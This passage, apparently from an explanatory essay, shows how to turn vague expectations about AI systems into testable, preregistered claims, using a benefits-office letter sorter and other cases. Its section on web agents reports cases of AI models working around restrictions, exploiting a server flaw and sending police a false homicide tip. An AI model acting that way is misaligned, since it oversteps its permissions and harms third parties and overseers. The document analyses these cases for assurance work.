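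If no one has measured the group, the office can ask a sample of tenants to volunteer the information, or add a safeguard that doesn't depend on knowing who is in the group, such as opening the routine pile sooner. Guessing who is in it from postcodes would only add another proxy to check. Until there is evidence, the claim should state that the group is untested, because "We found no difference between groups" is misleading when the team had no data that could show one.

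### When a change in the population ends a claim's validity

Sperrin and colleagues point out that a team always tests a model before people rely on it, so some gap in time is unavoidable. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) go further in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*. They argue that no prediction model is ever truly validated, because patients and ways of measuring them differ between places and change over time, and they therefore want more testing and monitoring. A hospital that took "no model is ever validated" literally would have no prediction model it could rely on. It is more practical to work out in advance which changes would invalidate a claim.

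Sometimes the mix of cases changes while the system's accuracy on each group stays the same. The benefits office's sorter catches 97% of urgent English letters and 72% of urgent letters in other languages, so each percentage-point rise in the share of urgent letters in other languages lowers the overall catch rate by a quarter of a point. At a share of 8%, the sorter just meets its 95% minimum, and at 16% it would catch 93%. If the office could accept 94%, it could add the condition "while no more than 12% of urgent letters are in languages other than English" to the claim. Staff can check the share every month, and if it passes 12%, they can recalculate the overall rate without a new test because they have a figure for each group.

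A change within a group is worse because reweighting old results can't reveal its effect. If the courts redesign their eviction notices, for instance, the 97% may no longer hold. Reweighting also can't account for kinds of letters that the test never included, such as those that arrive after the city takes over a benefit from another agency. Either change requires new test letters.

Counting the sorter's flags can give early warning, since it doesn't require knowing which flags are right. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted alerts from the first version of Epic's model as COVID-19 arrived. Between the three weeks before each health system's first COVID-19 case and the three weeks after it, the daily share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%. Total alerts rose 43% even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients.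 The University of Michigan paused its alerts in April 2020 after nurses complained that there were too many.

The researchers didn't measure accuracy, and the alerts may have been as accurate as before. But hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker. The earlier test results described a different set of patients, and the staff had no newer results. Michigan could pause the alerts because its nurses and doctors could still look for sepsis themselves. To do the same, the benefits office would need people who can still sort the post by hand.

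## Examples of claims to write down before evaluation

The benefits office can now replace "sort the post accurately" with the claims in the table. Each row starts with something a member of staff might say and ends with a result that would show the written claim to be false. Unless otherwise noted, the claims cover release 3 and all letters that reach the office in the next six months, and the tests use 95% confidence. The limits are placeholders until the office derives its own from harm, the old clerk's performance or its safeguards.

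| Vague expectation | Written claim | Reliance it exposes | Test | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It finds the urgent post" | The sorter marks at least 95% of urgent letters as urgent | Staff leave the routine pile unopened for 15 working days | Draw letters at random until 124 are urgent; two misses or fewer support the claim | 11 or more misses |
| "It won't swamp us" | It marks no more than 600 letters as urgent in any month | Staff can open the whole urgent pile within a working day | Count the urgent labels each month | One month above 600 |
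| "It copes with other languages" | It marks at least 80% of urgent letters in languages other than English as urgent | Nobody else reads these letters before they join a pile | 14 such letters; no misses support the claim | Six or more misses |
| "It knows when to ask" | It sends a person at least 95% of the letters whose scans a caseworker can't read | An unreadable letter doesn't become a routine one | 59 faint, cropped or blank scans; no misses support the claim | Seven or more misses |
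| "Somebody checks" | The clerk who looks through the routine pile each day finds at least 90% of the urgent letters in it | The office accepts a looser limit on the sorter because of the clerk | Plant copies of 29 letters that the sorter has missed; all 29 found supports the claim | Seven or more not found |
| "Updates make it better" | No release labels live post until it has passed the tests above | Old results still describe the installed release | Compare the version number on each label with a list of tested releases | One label from an untested release |
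| "It only sorts" | The sorter sends no messages and deletes nothing | The sorter's account has access to the office's email | Inspect the account's permissions, then its log every week | One message or deletion |
| "We'd manage without it" | If the sorter stops, staff sort each day's post by hand by the end of the next working day | Two people still know how to do it | Switch the sorter off for a day without warning | Any letter still unsorted at the deadline |

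A failed test doesn't always refute the claim. In the first row, a sorter that missed three of the 124 letters would have caught 97.6% of them. That is above the 95% limit, but the office couldn't be 95% confident that the true rate is above it too. It would take 11 misses for the office to be 95% confident that the true rate is below the limit. With three to ten misses, the test neither supports nor refutes the claim, and the office should treat the claim as unsupported because tenants would be harmed if it were false. If a test has just enough cases for a perfect score to support a claim that the failure rate is below 1%, 5% or 10%, it takes seven failures to refute that claim.

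A single message would refute the claim that the sorter will never send one, but no number of weeks without a message can establish it. The office can support the claim much better by removing the account's permission to send email, so the test begins with the permissions.

The last row also needs a decision about partial failure. If the sorter crashes and the software defaults every unlabelled letter to "routine", nobody will notice the outage. The office should send unlabelled letters to the urgent pile, where 480 extra letters in a day would be hard to miss.

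For updates, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, offer the template claim "AI system X remains acceptably safe after update U." They note that owners of AI applications often depend on models that a supplier can change without notice. To support the claim, they propose showing, among other evidence, that the new version has "no statistically significant degradation" on safety benchmarks. This condition is weak if the test is small. Suppose release 3 misses two of 59 urgent letters and release 4 misses six. The difference isn't statistically significant, but at those rates urgent letters in the routine pile would rise from about seven a month to about 20. The benefits office therefore requires every release to pass the original tests.

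### "A person will catch the errors"

The claim about the clerk deserves more suspicion than the others because it would justify using a worse sorter. If the claim is false, the office has no safeguard against the sorter's mistakes.

The job is also harder than it sounds, because the clerk would look through about 450 routine letters a day and come across a misfiled urgent one only about every other day. Planting urgent letters makes the clerk's catch rate easier to measure but also changes the job. Planting 29 over two months would make urgent letters in the routine pile more than twice as common as usual, and a clerk who finds them often may stay more alert. The test would therefore probably overstate the clerk's usual catch rate.

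#### How much depends on the reviewer

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates using AI to find mistakes in payments under SNAP, the American food-aid programme. Its main assumptions are that the AI system flags 80% of detectable errors and that a reviewer corrects 80% of the real errors among the flags, so 64% of detectable errors get fixed.

The simulation then varies each assumption separately and counts how many jurisdictions would reach their target:

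| Assumption changed | AI-only review | AI combined with ordinary review |
|---|---|---|
| AI flags 60% of detectable errors | 17 | 25 |
| AI flags 100% | 21 | 27 |
| Reviewers correct 60% of real flagged errors | 17 | 24 |
| Reviewers correct 100% | 21 | 27 |

With AI-only review, a weaker reviewer reduces the number of jurisdictions as much as a weaker model does, because either change lowers the share of detectable errors that get fixed to 48%. Many plans test the model but not the reviewer. If ordinary review continues alongside the AI system, it can still find errors the system didn't flag. These results come from a simulation that assumes the 80% figure for reviewers, so someone would have to measure it before relying on the totals.

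#### Experiments on people who see the model's answer first

The benefits office's clerk knows that the sorter has called every letter in the pile routine. *Confirmation bias*, a 2025 study of how people oversee language models, gives some reason to worry about the clerk knowing this. In the study's first experiment, participants estimated how likely a model's guess was to be right before and after interacting with the model. Only one of the two groups received the model's arguments for both possible answers.

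Participants moved less strongly towards the model's guess when it was wrong than when it was right, so they could partly tell the difference. But people in the group without the arguments were right only 69% of the time (95% confidence interval 65% to 73%), significantly less often than the model on its own. The 31% of answers they got wrong includes right guesses they rejected as well as wrong ones they accepted, so it is not the rate at which people accept errors. In an exploratory analysis, people who saw arguments for both answers did better when the guess was wrong. The office could try something similar by having a model draft the best reason for treating each borderline letter as urgent, and giving it to the clerk with the letter.

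In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people checked a chatbot's answers. Those who trusted chatbots more were more accurate when the answer was correct and less accurate when it was wrong. People who thought they were familiar with the subject also did worse on the wrong answers. If the effect of trust carries over to offices, a clerk who has seen the sorter get hundreds of letters right in a row may become worse at catching its mistakes, so improving the sorter could weaken the clerk's check.

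A reviewer also has to know the right answer. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of 770 questions about benefit programmes and a randomised experiment with caseworkers. Caseworkers without a chatbot got 49% right. The others saw chatbot suggestions whose accuracy the researchers controlled, from 53% to 100%. Even the least accurate suggestions were right slightly more often than the caseworkers without a chatbot, so a caseworker who overruled them could easily replace a right answer with a wrong one. Recognising an eviction notice is easier than answering these questions, which were about complicated rules. But the design would suit the benefits office well, because deciding in advance which suggestions are wrong makes it possible to count exactly how many wrong suggestions caseworkers accept.

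#### Evidence that review with AI works

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested a tool for people who check debt claims before a court rules against someone who hasn't responded. Reviewers checked each case against requirements such as a correct address for the debtor. With the tool, their accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points, a relative gain of 6.0%, implying a rise from about 88% to 94%, and they spent over 25% less time on each requirement. Errors about the debtor's address fell by 48%, and errors about the balance of the debt by 62%. The tool gave citations, so reviewers could check its answers against the documents. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* reports that a chatbot raised caseworkers' accuracy by 40% on average in a randomised trial in Los Angeles, with the largest gains on the hardest cases, but that use tended to decline during a 14-week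 pilot.

These studies give good reasons to provide people with AI tools, but an average gain doesn't establish that people catch the tool's mistakes. Suppose caseworkers who sort 85% of letters correctly on their own get an AI tool that is right 95% of the time, and they accept every label. Their accuracy rises by ten percentage points, even though they catch none of the tool's mistakes. To support the claim "a person will catch the errors", a team needs results for the cases in which the tool was wrong.

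The reviewer also has to see those cases. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI assurance in public services, argues that appointing competent reviewers is not enough, because oversight partly depends on which outputs reach them. Its experiment covered one model and one document-classification task, and did not test reviewers. At the benefits office, the clerk looks only at the routine pile, and so never sees a letter that the sorter's software loses. A fuller version of the claim would have parts that could each fail separately: the clerk sees every letter marked routine, finds at least 90% of the urgent ones, and does so by the end of the next working day at the normal workload.

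### A clinical risk score and a customer-service assistant

The same columns work for other systems. The first three rows of the table are for hospital scores like those used to predict sepsis or choose patients for extra care, and the last three are for a chatbot at an invented train company. As before, the limits are only examples.

| Vague expectation | Written claim | Reliance it exposes | Test | Result that would refute it |
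|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It catches sepsis early" | At this hospital's alert threshold, the score flags at least 60% of adult inpatients who develop sepsis before anyone orders antibiotics | Nurses take a low score as reassurance | Three months of local records, including each patient's first hour | The whole 95% confidence interval is below 60% |
| "It picks the patients who need help most" | At the entry threshold, Black and White patients have the same average number of chronic conditions, to within 10% | Predicted cost can stand in for medical need | Compare diagnoses and laboratory results at the threshold | The whole interval is outside 10% |
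| "Staff respond to alerts" | A nurse sees at least 90% of flagged patients within 30 minutes, day or night | Enough nurses are free at 3 a.m. | Times in the records, with nights counted separately | The whole interval, for days or for nights, is below 90% |
| "It knows our refund rules" | At most 1% of its answers about refunds contradict the rules in force that day | Customers buy tickets on the strength of the answer | Staff check 299 random answers; none wrong supports the claim | Seven or more wrong answers |
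| "It hands over when it should" | It transfers at least 95% of customers who ask for a person or report a danger, within two replies | Somebody is on duty to take the transfer | 59 staged conversations at different hours; all transferred supports the claim | Seven or more not transferred |
| "It won't give money away" | It issues no refund without a member of staff's approval | The chatbot's account can reach the payment system | Inspect permissions, then match refunds with approvals | One refund without approval |

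Two of these claims are mostly about what staff do. Even if the score flags every case of sepsis, it won't help patients if no nurse responds, and a chatbot that correctly transfers a frightened passenger won't help if the queue is closed. A supplier probably wouldn't test either claim, because it doesn't control the nurses' rota or the queue, so the hospital and the train company have to.

### An agent that acts on websites

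An agent that fills in forms and follows links can affect people who have never heard of it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude models, during tests and work inside the company, exploited a software flaw on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, or got around a restriction on data or a limit in their own browsing tool. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the security incidents it had reported earlier in the year.

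Most of these actions were forms of what Anthropic calls "persistence", in which the model "works around a restriction instead of stopping", according to *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), an Associated Press report in Fortune. People who give an agent a task usually assume that it will stop at a login page or a demand for payment, as most employees would. They are relying on default behaviour, and this assumption is easy to leave unwritten because it seems too obvious. Anthropic's cases show that it can be false even for a company testing its own models.

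The claim that an agent "stops when it meets a restriction" is a good start, but it needs to be more specific. The team has to list what counts as a restriction, such as a login, a fee, a blocked address or a refusal by one of the agent's tools. It also has to define stopping, perhaps as making no further attempt to reach the same data and telling the user why. The test needs tasks that the agent can't finish without getting past the restriction, on copies of websites where a way around it exists. Otherwise even the most persistent agent would pass, because it would have to stop.

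This claim would not have covered every case. In one test, a model sent an invented tip about an unsolved homicide through a police department's public form, and nothing on the site restricted it from doing so. The model had been told not to buy anything, sign in, open accounts, give out personal data or send anything destructive, "but the instructions did not rule out form submissions", according to an Anthropic passage quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). A list of prohibited actions nearly always leaves something out. A claim that lists permitted actions is safer because it excludes any action nobody thought of.

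Philadelphia police criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report a fake murder tip its AI model had sent them, even though the tip had been marked as spam and never reached investigators (The Straits Times, *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police*, 2026). A team that assumes it would notice such an action should therefore write down how quickly it would notice.

Other mistakes matter more for the user than for the website. *Can AI agents help people apply for SNAP part 1*, by the software company Propel, describes an exploratory test, with no real applicants, of agents that filled in applications for food aid. At their best, the agents uploaded documents and noticed discrepancies, but they also entered wrong information and accepted legal terms on the user's behalf. Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) reports that even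 a slight mismatch in the income stated on different applications can lead to eligible people being removed from a benefit programme.

| Vague expectation | Written claim | Reliance it exposes | Test | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It stops when it's told no" | After a listed restriction, the agent makes no other attempt to reach the same data and reports the refusal, in at least 99% of cases | The agent's defaults match an employee's sense of what is allowed | 299 tasks on copied sites that each have a way around; no attempts support the claim | Seven or more attempts |
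| "It only does what we asked" | It submits only forms that the task names | The instructions cover everything it might do | Tasks that lead past other forms, then a weekly check of the log | One submission of another form |
| "It fills forms in correctly" | At least 99% of completed applications match the user's documents in every field | The user won't reread the form | 299 invented applicants; no application with an error supports the claim | Seven or more applications with an error |
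| "It wouldn't sign for me" | It accepts no legal terms before the user has approved them | The user remains the one who agrees | Match each acceptance in the log with an approval | One acceptance without approval |
| "We'd notice" | Staff learn of any action outside the permitted list within one working day | Somebody reads the alerts | Stage 29 such actions on copied sites | One that staff don't learn of in time |

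Anthropic thought it might have avoided some failures if the tasks had clearly stated their targets, permitted actions and network boundaries, according to a summary on the Korean developers' forum PyTorchKR, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026). It added that people give models vague tasks every day, so it also uses training and classifiers as defences. Better instructions make these claims more likely to be true, but a team still has to test them, as the experiment on unstated requirements in prompts suggested for simpler tasks. The test should include some badly written instructions.

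### Two sets of claims published in 2026

Real projects rarely publish their claims. Two that did differ mainly in how precisely they name the cases covered.

The first example comes from a digital twin, a virtual copy of a physical system that its developers keep supplied with data. Britain's air traffic service NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter are building one of UK airspace to train and test AI air traffic controllers. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (Keane, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) sets out the twin's assurance case, whose main claim is that the twin has "sufficient fidelity and accuracy for its intended uses". The case defines almost every word of that claim and supports it with narrower claims. One is that a predictor of flight paths has "sufficient accuracy and fidelity for descending B738 aircraft", a type of Boeing 737.

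The second example is a pilot system that scores suppliers' bids for a government. Two people used to score each bid independently. In the pilot, GPT-4o replaces one of them. The main claim, from Lee and colleagues, is that the new process is "at least as safe, fair, and reliable" as the old one, on relevant measures. Nobody knows the correct score for a bid, so the test measured how often the two reviewers in each process gave inconsistent scores.

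| Part of a claim | Airspace twin | Tender evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| System and version | Names the twin, and gives each language model in it a separate claim, but no release number | Names the process but not the model or its version |
| Property | Accuracy and fidelity, each with a definition | Safety, fairness and reliability, though the published figures cover only inconsistency |
| Limit | 100% on some tests and better than an existing model on others, but often only "sufficient" | No worse than two people, and below 5% |
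| Population and conditions | Civil aircraft in a stated band of airspace, divided by manoeuvre and type | "Relevant" measures, without the kinds of bid |
| Required certainty | Statistical significance for some comparisons, at a level still to be chosen | 95% |

#### The airspace twin

The best part of this case is how it defines the population. The claims cover civil flights between 19,500 and 66,000 feet in the airspace that London Area Control manages, as well as the simplified airspace that trainee controllers use. Keane and colleagues divide the claims about predictions by manoeuvre and aircraft type, because a predictor could do well on average but badly on one type. They also disclose that the predictor was trained on data from July to September 2019, so anyone who wants to use the twin for winter traffic in 2026 knows to ask whether the predictions hold for that season and year.

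The limits are weaker because they only require average predictions to be better than those of BADA, an industry-standard model of aircraft performance. That is a reasonable minimum, but a controller also needs to know whether the errors are small enough. Aircraft in this airspace must stay five nautical miles apart horizontally unless they are far enough apart in height, so the team could derive a limit on the errors from that distance.

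A language model generates practice scenarios from requests that specify, for example, the number of aircraft. For scenarios in which no two aircraft come into conflict, the team requires the model to pass 100% of the tests. GPT-5 did so after receiving feedback on its errors. But the tests use ten artificial sectors for each setting, and passing all ten shows, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate for that setting is below about 26%. The evidence is stronger if the settings are similar enough to pool. A 100% pass mark is sensible for the test, but the claim about future scenarios should have a separate, lower threshold.

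Keane and colleagues say they don't yet claim to have assured the twin. Their case lists the evidence they need and the thresholds it must meet, so gaps such as not specifying what counts as "sufficient" are work still to be done.

#### The tender-evaluation system

On 200 synthetic bids, two human reviewers were inconsistent 3.0% of the time on average, compared with 2.8% for a human paired with the AI system. Lee and colleagues conclude that the new process is no worse and that the government can safely adopt it.

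The 5% limit is ambiguous. Lee and colleagues define it as a limit on Δ, the difference between the two processes, but then compare it with the new process's 2.8% rate. If it limits the difference, the new process could be inconsistent 8% of the time and still pass, which is well over twice the human rate. If it limits the new process's rate, passing is little evidence of whether the new process is worse than the old one. The claim needs to specify which quantity the 5% applies to.

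The evidence for "no worse" is also weak. If the percentages are shares of the 200 bids, the processes differ by less than half a bid. A rough calculation, treating the two results as independent, puts the true difference between about 3.5 points in favour of the new process and 3 points against it. That range would support a claim that the new process is no more than five points worse, but not a claim that it is no more than two points worse.

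A bigger problem is the assumption that consistency is a good proxy for fairness and reliability. Two reviewers can agree because they share a prejudice, for instance in favour of bids with polished English. The human and the AI system also assessed each bid independently in the test, but in use the system gives the remaining reviewer scores and justifications. The reviewer may then start to agree with it, for the reasons that the experiments on human review suggest. Inconsistency would fall, but the process would no longer have an independent second opinion. A claim about this reliance would be that the human reviewer records a score before seeing the AI system's. The team could check this against the times in the log.

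### What the EU AI Act requires in writing

European law will make some suppliers write down several of these claims. The EU's AI Act puts the duty on providers, the companies or public bodies that develop a high-risk AI system or have one developed, and sell it or put it into service under their own name. Under Article 13, the instructions that come with the system must state:

- its intended purpose
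- its level of accuracy, including the metrics, as the provider has tested it
- any known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect that accuracy
- when appropriate, its performance for specific people or groups on whom the provider intends it to be used
- the measures for human oversight.

Article 11 and Annex IV also require technical documentation before the system goes on the market, including the system's version, the overall accuracy the provider expects for the intended purpose, and the accuracy for specific people or groups.

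This covers the system, the property and much of the population. The Act is less specific about the other parts of a claim. It requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy without giving a number, and it doesn't require providers to state how certain they are of their figures. Providers must describe the human oversight, but not how many errors the overseer catches. Article 14 does, however, require that overseers be able to remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

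The duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk uses, but an amendment that came into force on 27 July postponed them, as the National Law Review (2026) reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for uses listed in the Act, such as deciding who is eligible for public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

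Even then, a benefits office in the EU might receive none of this from the supplier of its letter sorter. The Act exempts some systems that perform only a "narrow procedural task", and its preamble gives sorting incoming documents into categories as an example, on the grounds that such tasks pose only limited risks. That is reasonable if someone opens every category the same day, but this office leaves one of them for 15 working days, which legislators could not have known.

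## Should claims be fixed before evaluation begins?

All the claims in the previous section's tables come before their tests, and writing them could take the benefits office several weeks. It could instead start testing at once and decide afterwards what the results show. The argument for writing claims first has four premises:

1. A test result supports or refutes only a stated claim.
2. People who choose a claim after seeing the results can fit it to them.
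3. If nobody states what people rely on, a test covers it only by luck.
4. Writing claims costs less than discovering the gap in use.

### What a test result can support

*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) separates measurements from the conclusions people draw from them. It quotes the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl, who wrote in 1955, "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." Suppose a model correctly answers 15 of 20 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. This measurement is reasonable evidence that the model can answer linear algebra questions from a textbook, but poor evidence that it reasons as well as a human expert, because reasoning also takes common sense and adaptability. Nobody can judge how good the evidence is without knowing which claim it is meant to support.

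Validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support an interpretation of a test score for a particular use. Salaudeen and colleagues take five types of validity from psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement. The last column shows how each type applies to the letter sorter.

| Type of validity | Question | At the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Does the test cover all the relevant cases? | Do the test letters include handwritten notes? |
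| Criterion | Does the score agree with a trusted standard, or predict a later outcome? | Do releases that score well on the supplier's test also do well on letters that caseworkers have labelled? |
| Construct | Does the test measure the abstract quality that people care about? | Does "urgent" in the test mean harm to the writer, or only a printed deadline? |
| External | Does the result hold in other settings? | Will a result from March hold in December? |
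| Consequential | What happens when people act on the score? | Will a score of 96% lead a manager to stop the daily check of the routine pile? |

How much each type of validity matters depends on the claim. The main worked example is GPQA, a set of expert-written multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that people outside the field find very hard. One might claim from a high score that a model can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in these sciences. The test measures exactly that, so the main concerns are content and external validity. Expert question writers help, but they may have neglected some subfields, and evaluators should check the result against other science tests.

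The claim that a higher GPQA score predicts a higher mark in a doctoral qualifying exam requires evidence that the two are correlated, which is called criterion validity. A claim about general reasoning ability is harder to support because nobody can measure that ability directly. The score would have to agree with other measures of reasoning and differ from measures of unrelated things, such as memorisation. Researchers would also need an account of how reasoning relates to other abilities and to observable behaviour, and Salaudeen and colleagues say that AI research has no explicit one.

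Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a brief for policymakers, reduces the method to asking what someone is claiming, what they tested, and whether the two match. Evaluators often neglect the last question. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) notes that construct validity has received little attention in AI evaluation.

But all three questions can also be asked of an existing test, and this is the best objection to using the premise as a reason to write claims first. Salaudeen and colleagues accept that people can start from a claim and design a test for it, or start from a measurement and work out which claims it supports. They think the second route is increasingly common, and sensible when one group runs tests and another draws conclusions, since nobody can build a new evaluation for every claim. *From Measurement to Meaning* (Koyejo, 2025), a talk on the same framework,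 also includes both approaches.

The drawback of starting from a measurement is usually a narrower claim. If the supplier has a good test on English letters from a similar city, the benefits office can write a claim about English letters and save its own effort for the other letters. The first premise therefore shows that a result needs a claim, but not that the claim has to be written before the measurement is made.

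### Choosing the claim after seeing the results

The order matters more when people can choose among many possible claims. Suppose the sorter really catches 94% of every kind of urgent letter, so a claim of 95% is false for any kind. The sorter has about a 2.6% chance of catching all 59 letters in a test of one kind. If the office tests 59 letters of each of 20 kinds, which is about six months of urgent post, there is about a 41% chance that at least one kind gets a perfect score. The office could then write a claim about that kind, and a reader who saw only those 59 letters could not tell that the office had chosen the kind after testing.

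Lowering the limit after the test causes a different problem. If the sorter misses nine of 124 urgent letters, the test can't support a 95% limit, but it does support 87% with 95% confidence. The office could truthfully claim 87%, though that limit would allow 26 urgent letters a month to wait three weeks. The office would also have based the limit on what the sorter can do instead of what tenants can bear.

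#### People who discover their criteria by grading

Fixing a claim before evaluation can be difficult because people may not know what they want until they see some results. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in which nine industry practitioners used EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria for a language model's output and writes automatic checks for them. Their task was to extract the names of people, organisations and other entities from 100 tweets. They graded outputs as good or bad, and the tool selected the checks that best matched their grades.

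Practitioners changed their criteria as they graded outputs, which Shankar and colleagues call **criteria drift**. Some added criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and some also reinterpreted existing ones. Two people first required every extracted entity to be a proper noun, but after seeing the model's outputs, they required this of only most entities. Another hadn't decided whether to accept "Nike" when the tweet said "#Nike", and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." Shankar and colleagues conclude that nobody can completely determine the criteria before people judge outputs. They doubt that more time would solve this, because the criteria depended on the outputs, and a new model or prompt would produce different outputs.

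This is strong evidence against writing a final list of claims before anyone has seen an output, but weaker evidence against fixing claims at all. The person who noticed the hashtag problem had found a gap in a definition. A caseworker might find a similar gap on first seeing an undated note from someone with no food. The people who relaxed the rule about proper nouns may have realised it was needlessly strict, or may just have lowered the standard to suit the model. We can't tell which from the exercise, because nobody was going to use the names. It also involved only nine people for about an hour each, and did not follow any system into use.

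Later work found that people who saw a model's answers while writing criteria learned from them, but also did something closer to fitting the criteria to the answers. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024), five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten people who had used services like theirs wrote criteria for a chatbot's answers. They wrote some criteria after reading only the question, and more after reading answers from three models. Seeing the answers helped the experts catch real mistakes. For example, one dietitian added a rule against the paleo diet after a model recommended it for weight loss.

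The answers also changed what the experts paid attention to. Before seeing any, they wrote no criteria about visual formatting. Afterwards, the dietitians added 1.4 on average and the teachers 1.8. The dietitians had written an average of 2.6 criteria about asking the user follow-up questions, but added only 0.6 after seeing answers. The researchers ask whether this is criteria drift or overfitting to the outputs, but their design can't distinguish the two, partly because no group got extra time to think without seeing answers. The results still give a team a reason to record what its experts want before showing them any answers.

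#### Versions, fresh letters and a dated plan

The benefits office can allow for criteria drift without fitting the claim to the results that will decide whether it passes. Caseworkers would write version 1 before they see any of the sorter's labels. They would then run last month's letters through the sorter, argue about the results and revise the claim as often as they like, keeping each version and the reason for each change. When they are satisfied, they would **preregister** the final version, which means putting the claim, the sample size and the pass mark into a dated record before collecting the deciding results. That final test would use letters that nobody had looked at during the revisions.

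Assurance teams have to fix their claims before the test used to decide whether to rely on the system. They can look at some outputs before fixing the claims, and it is probably better if they do.

The method works less well for rare cases, such as urgent letters in languages other than English. If the office uses half of two months' supply for exploring, it has only 16 letters left, far too few to support a 95% limit.

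Revising the claim and retesting also gives a bad system more chances to pass. A sorter that catches 94% of urgent letters has a 2.6% chance of passing one test of 59 urgent letters, but if the office revises the claim ten times and runs a fresh test each time, the chance that it passes at least once is about 23%. The record of versions doesn't prevent this, but it lets a reader count the attempts if the office records the failures. Preregistration has a similar weakness, because a team can run a private test before it registers the plan. It also doesn't improve a bad claim. The office could preregister "at least 95% accurate" and test it honestly, even though that is the wrong claim to test.

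Someone also has to decide which changes to accept. Asgari, Ying and colleagues (*Rubrics Carry the Standard*, 2026) tested what happens when a language model revises the standard by itself. They built 12 invented cloud computing systems with known security weaknesses, wrote correct and flawed reports about them, and had models grade the reports with checklists. A report passed only if it passed every check.

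They then had a model review the checklists for ambiguity and gaps, without giving it any human judgements. The model added requirements to a hand-written checklist that were not part of the task, such as advice on how to fix each weakness, and the share of correct reports that passed fell from 97% to 6%. Another checklist included a check, learned from human labels, that failed any report that left out a real weakness. The model deleted that check as "vague", and the share of unanticipated omissions that the checklist caught fell from 100% to between 8% and 25%.

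To measure the effect of such deletions, Asgari and colleagues split the credit for catching each flawed report equally among the checks that had failed it, so each of three checks would get a third. They split the blame for failing a correct report the same way. Of 186 deleted checks, 78 had caught a flaw that no other check caught, and only two had failed any correct reports. When the researchers accepted changes only after examining these figures, and protected the checks that came from human labels, nine out of ten checklists that would have drifted stayed within five percentage points of their starting quality.

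The experiment was about checklists for grading, so applying it to an office's claims is a guess. But the office could easily copy the rule of checking, before anyone deletes a claim, which failures only that claim has caught. This would require labelled letters, and an office with few of them would have to rely on argument.

### Reliance that nobody states

The same experiment supports the third premise fairly directly. In one condition, Asgari and colleagues gave the graders no checklist and asked only for a verdict, without telling them to check whether the reports were complete. One model passed every report that had left out an important weakness, and the other two passed 83% and 75% of them. A grader caught 52% of all flawed reports with two hand-written checks, 74% with four, and all of them with six.

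Two of the models noticed some omissions without being asked, so the premise is a little too strong. A competent tester will notice some things that nobody wrote down. But the office shouldn't count on this when a missed letter could lead to someone losing their home.

#### Models with too many uses

One objection is that nobody could write all the claims in advance. A general-purpose model may draft contracts in one office and explain algebra in another. Stanford HAI points out that developers rarely train or test such models for one specific task. Instead, they test for abstract skills such as reasoning and hope these will be useful everywhere.

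An organisation that uses a model should limit its claims to one deployment. The benefits office relies on its sorter for perhaps a dozen things, and it doesn't need to know whether the model behind the sorter can also explain algebra. The tables in the previous section cover most of what the office relies on.

This answer helps the developer much less, because the developer has no single deployment to describe. It can publish exact measurements and the conditions under which they were made, so that customers can work out which narrower claims the measurements support, but many customers will lack the staff to do that. People also find new uses for a model. If caseworkers start asking the same model to summarise letters, the claims about sorting will still be true but won't cover the summaries. The office needs a rule that a new use requires new claims, and someone who would notice when staff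 ignore it.

#### Failures that no claim names

A better objection is that exploratory testing may find failures that no list of claims would have included. People who try to break a system don't need a list to notice that something has gone badly wrong. Few teams, for example, would have thought to name the failure in which a Claude model sent a false tip to Philadelphia police. Searching for such failures deliberately is also much better than relying on luck to find them. Salaudeen and colleagues recommend red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke failures, as a way to find what a test has left out.

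A team should therefore explore, and no rule should limit it to testing written claims. But exploration can't establish how often mistakes occur. If testers spend a week on the sorter and find 15 strange mistakes, the office still doesn't know whether it can leave the routine pile unopened for 15 working days. It has to turn the mistakes that matter into claims and test those claims on new letters.

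A broad claim can also catch some failures that nobody predicted. In the security experiment, the check learned from human labels tested whether a report mentioned every other real weakness in the system, and it caught all the omissions that the checklist's author had not anticipated. This worked because the grader had a complete inventory of weaknesses to compare with the report, whereas the benefits office has no inventory of everything that could go wrong with a letter.

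Listing every claim anyone can think of doesn't solve the problem either. In one test, model-generated checklists for the security reports caught every flaw but passed only 4% to 8% of correct reports, mainly because they included requirements nobody needed. An office that tests claims nobody relies on could likewise reject sorters that would have worked well for it.

### What writing claims costs

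Whether it is cheaper to write claims or to discover the gap in use depends on what is at stake. Writing them saves money if

*c* < *p* × *q* × (*L* − *F*)

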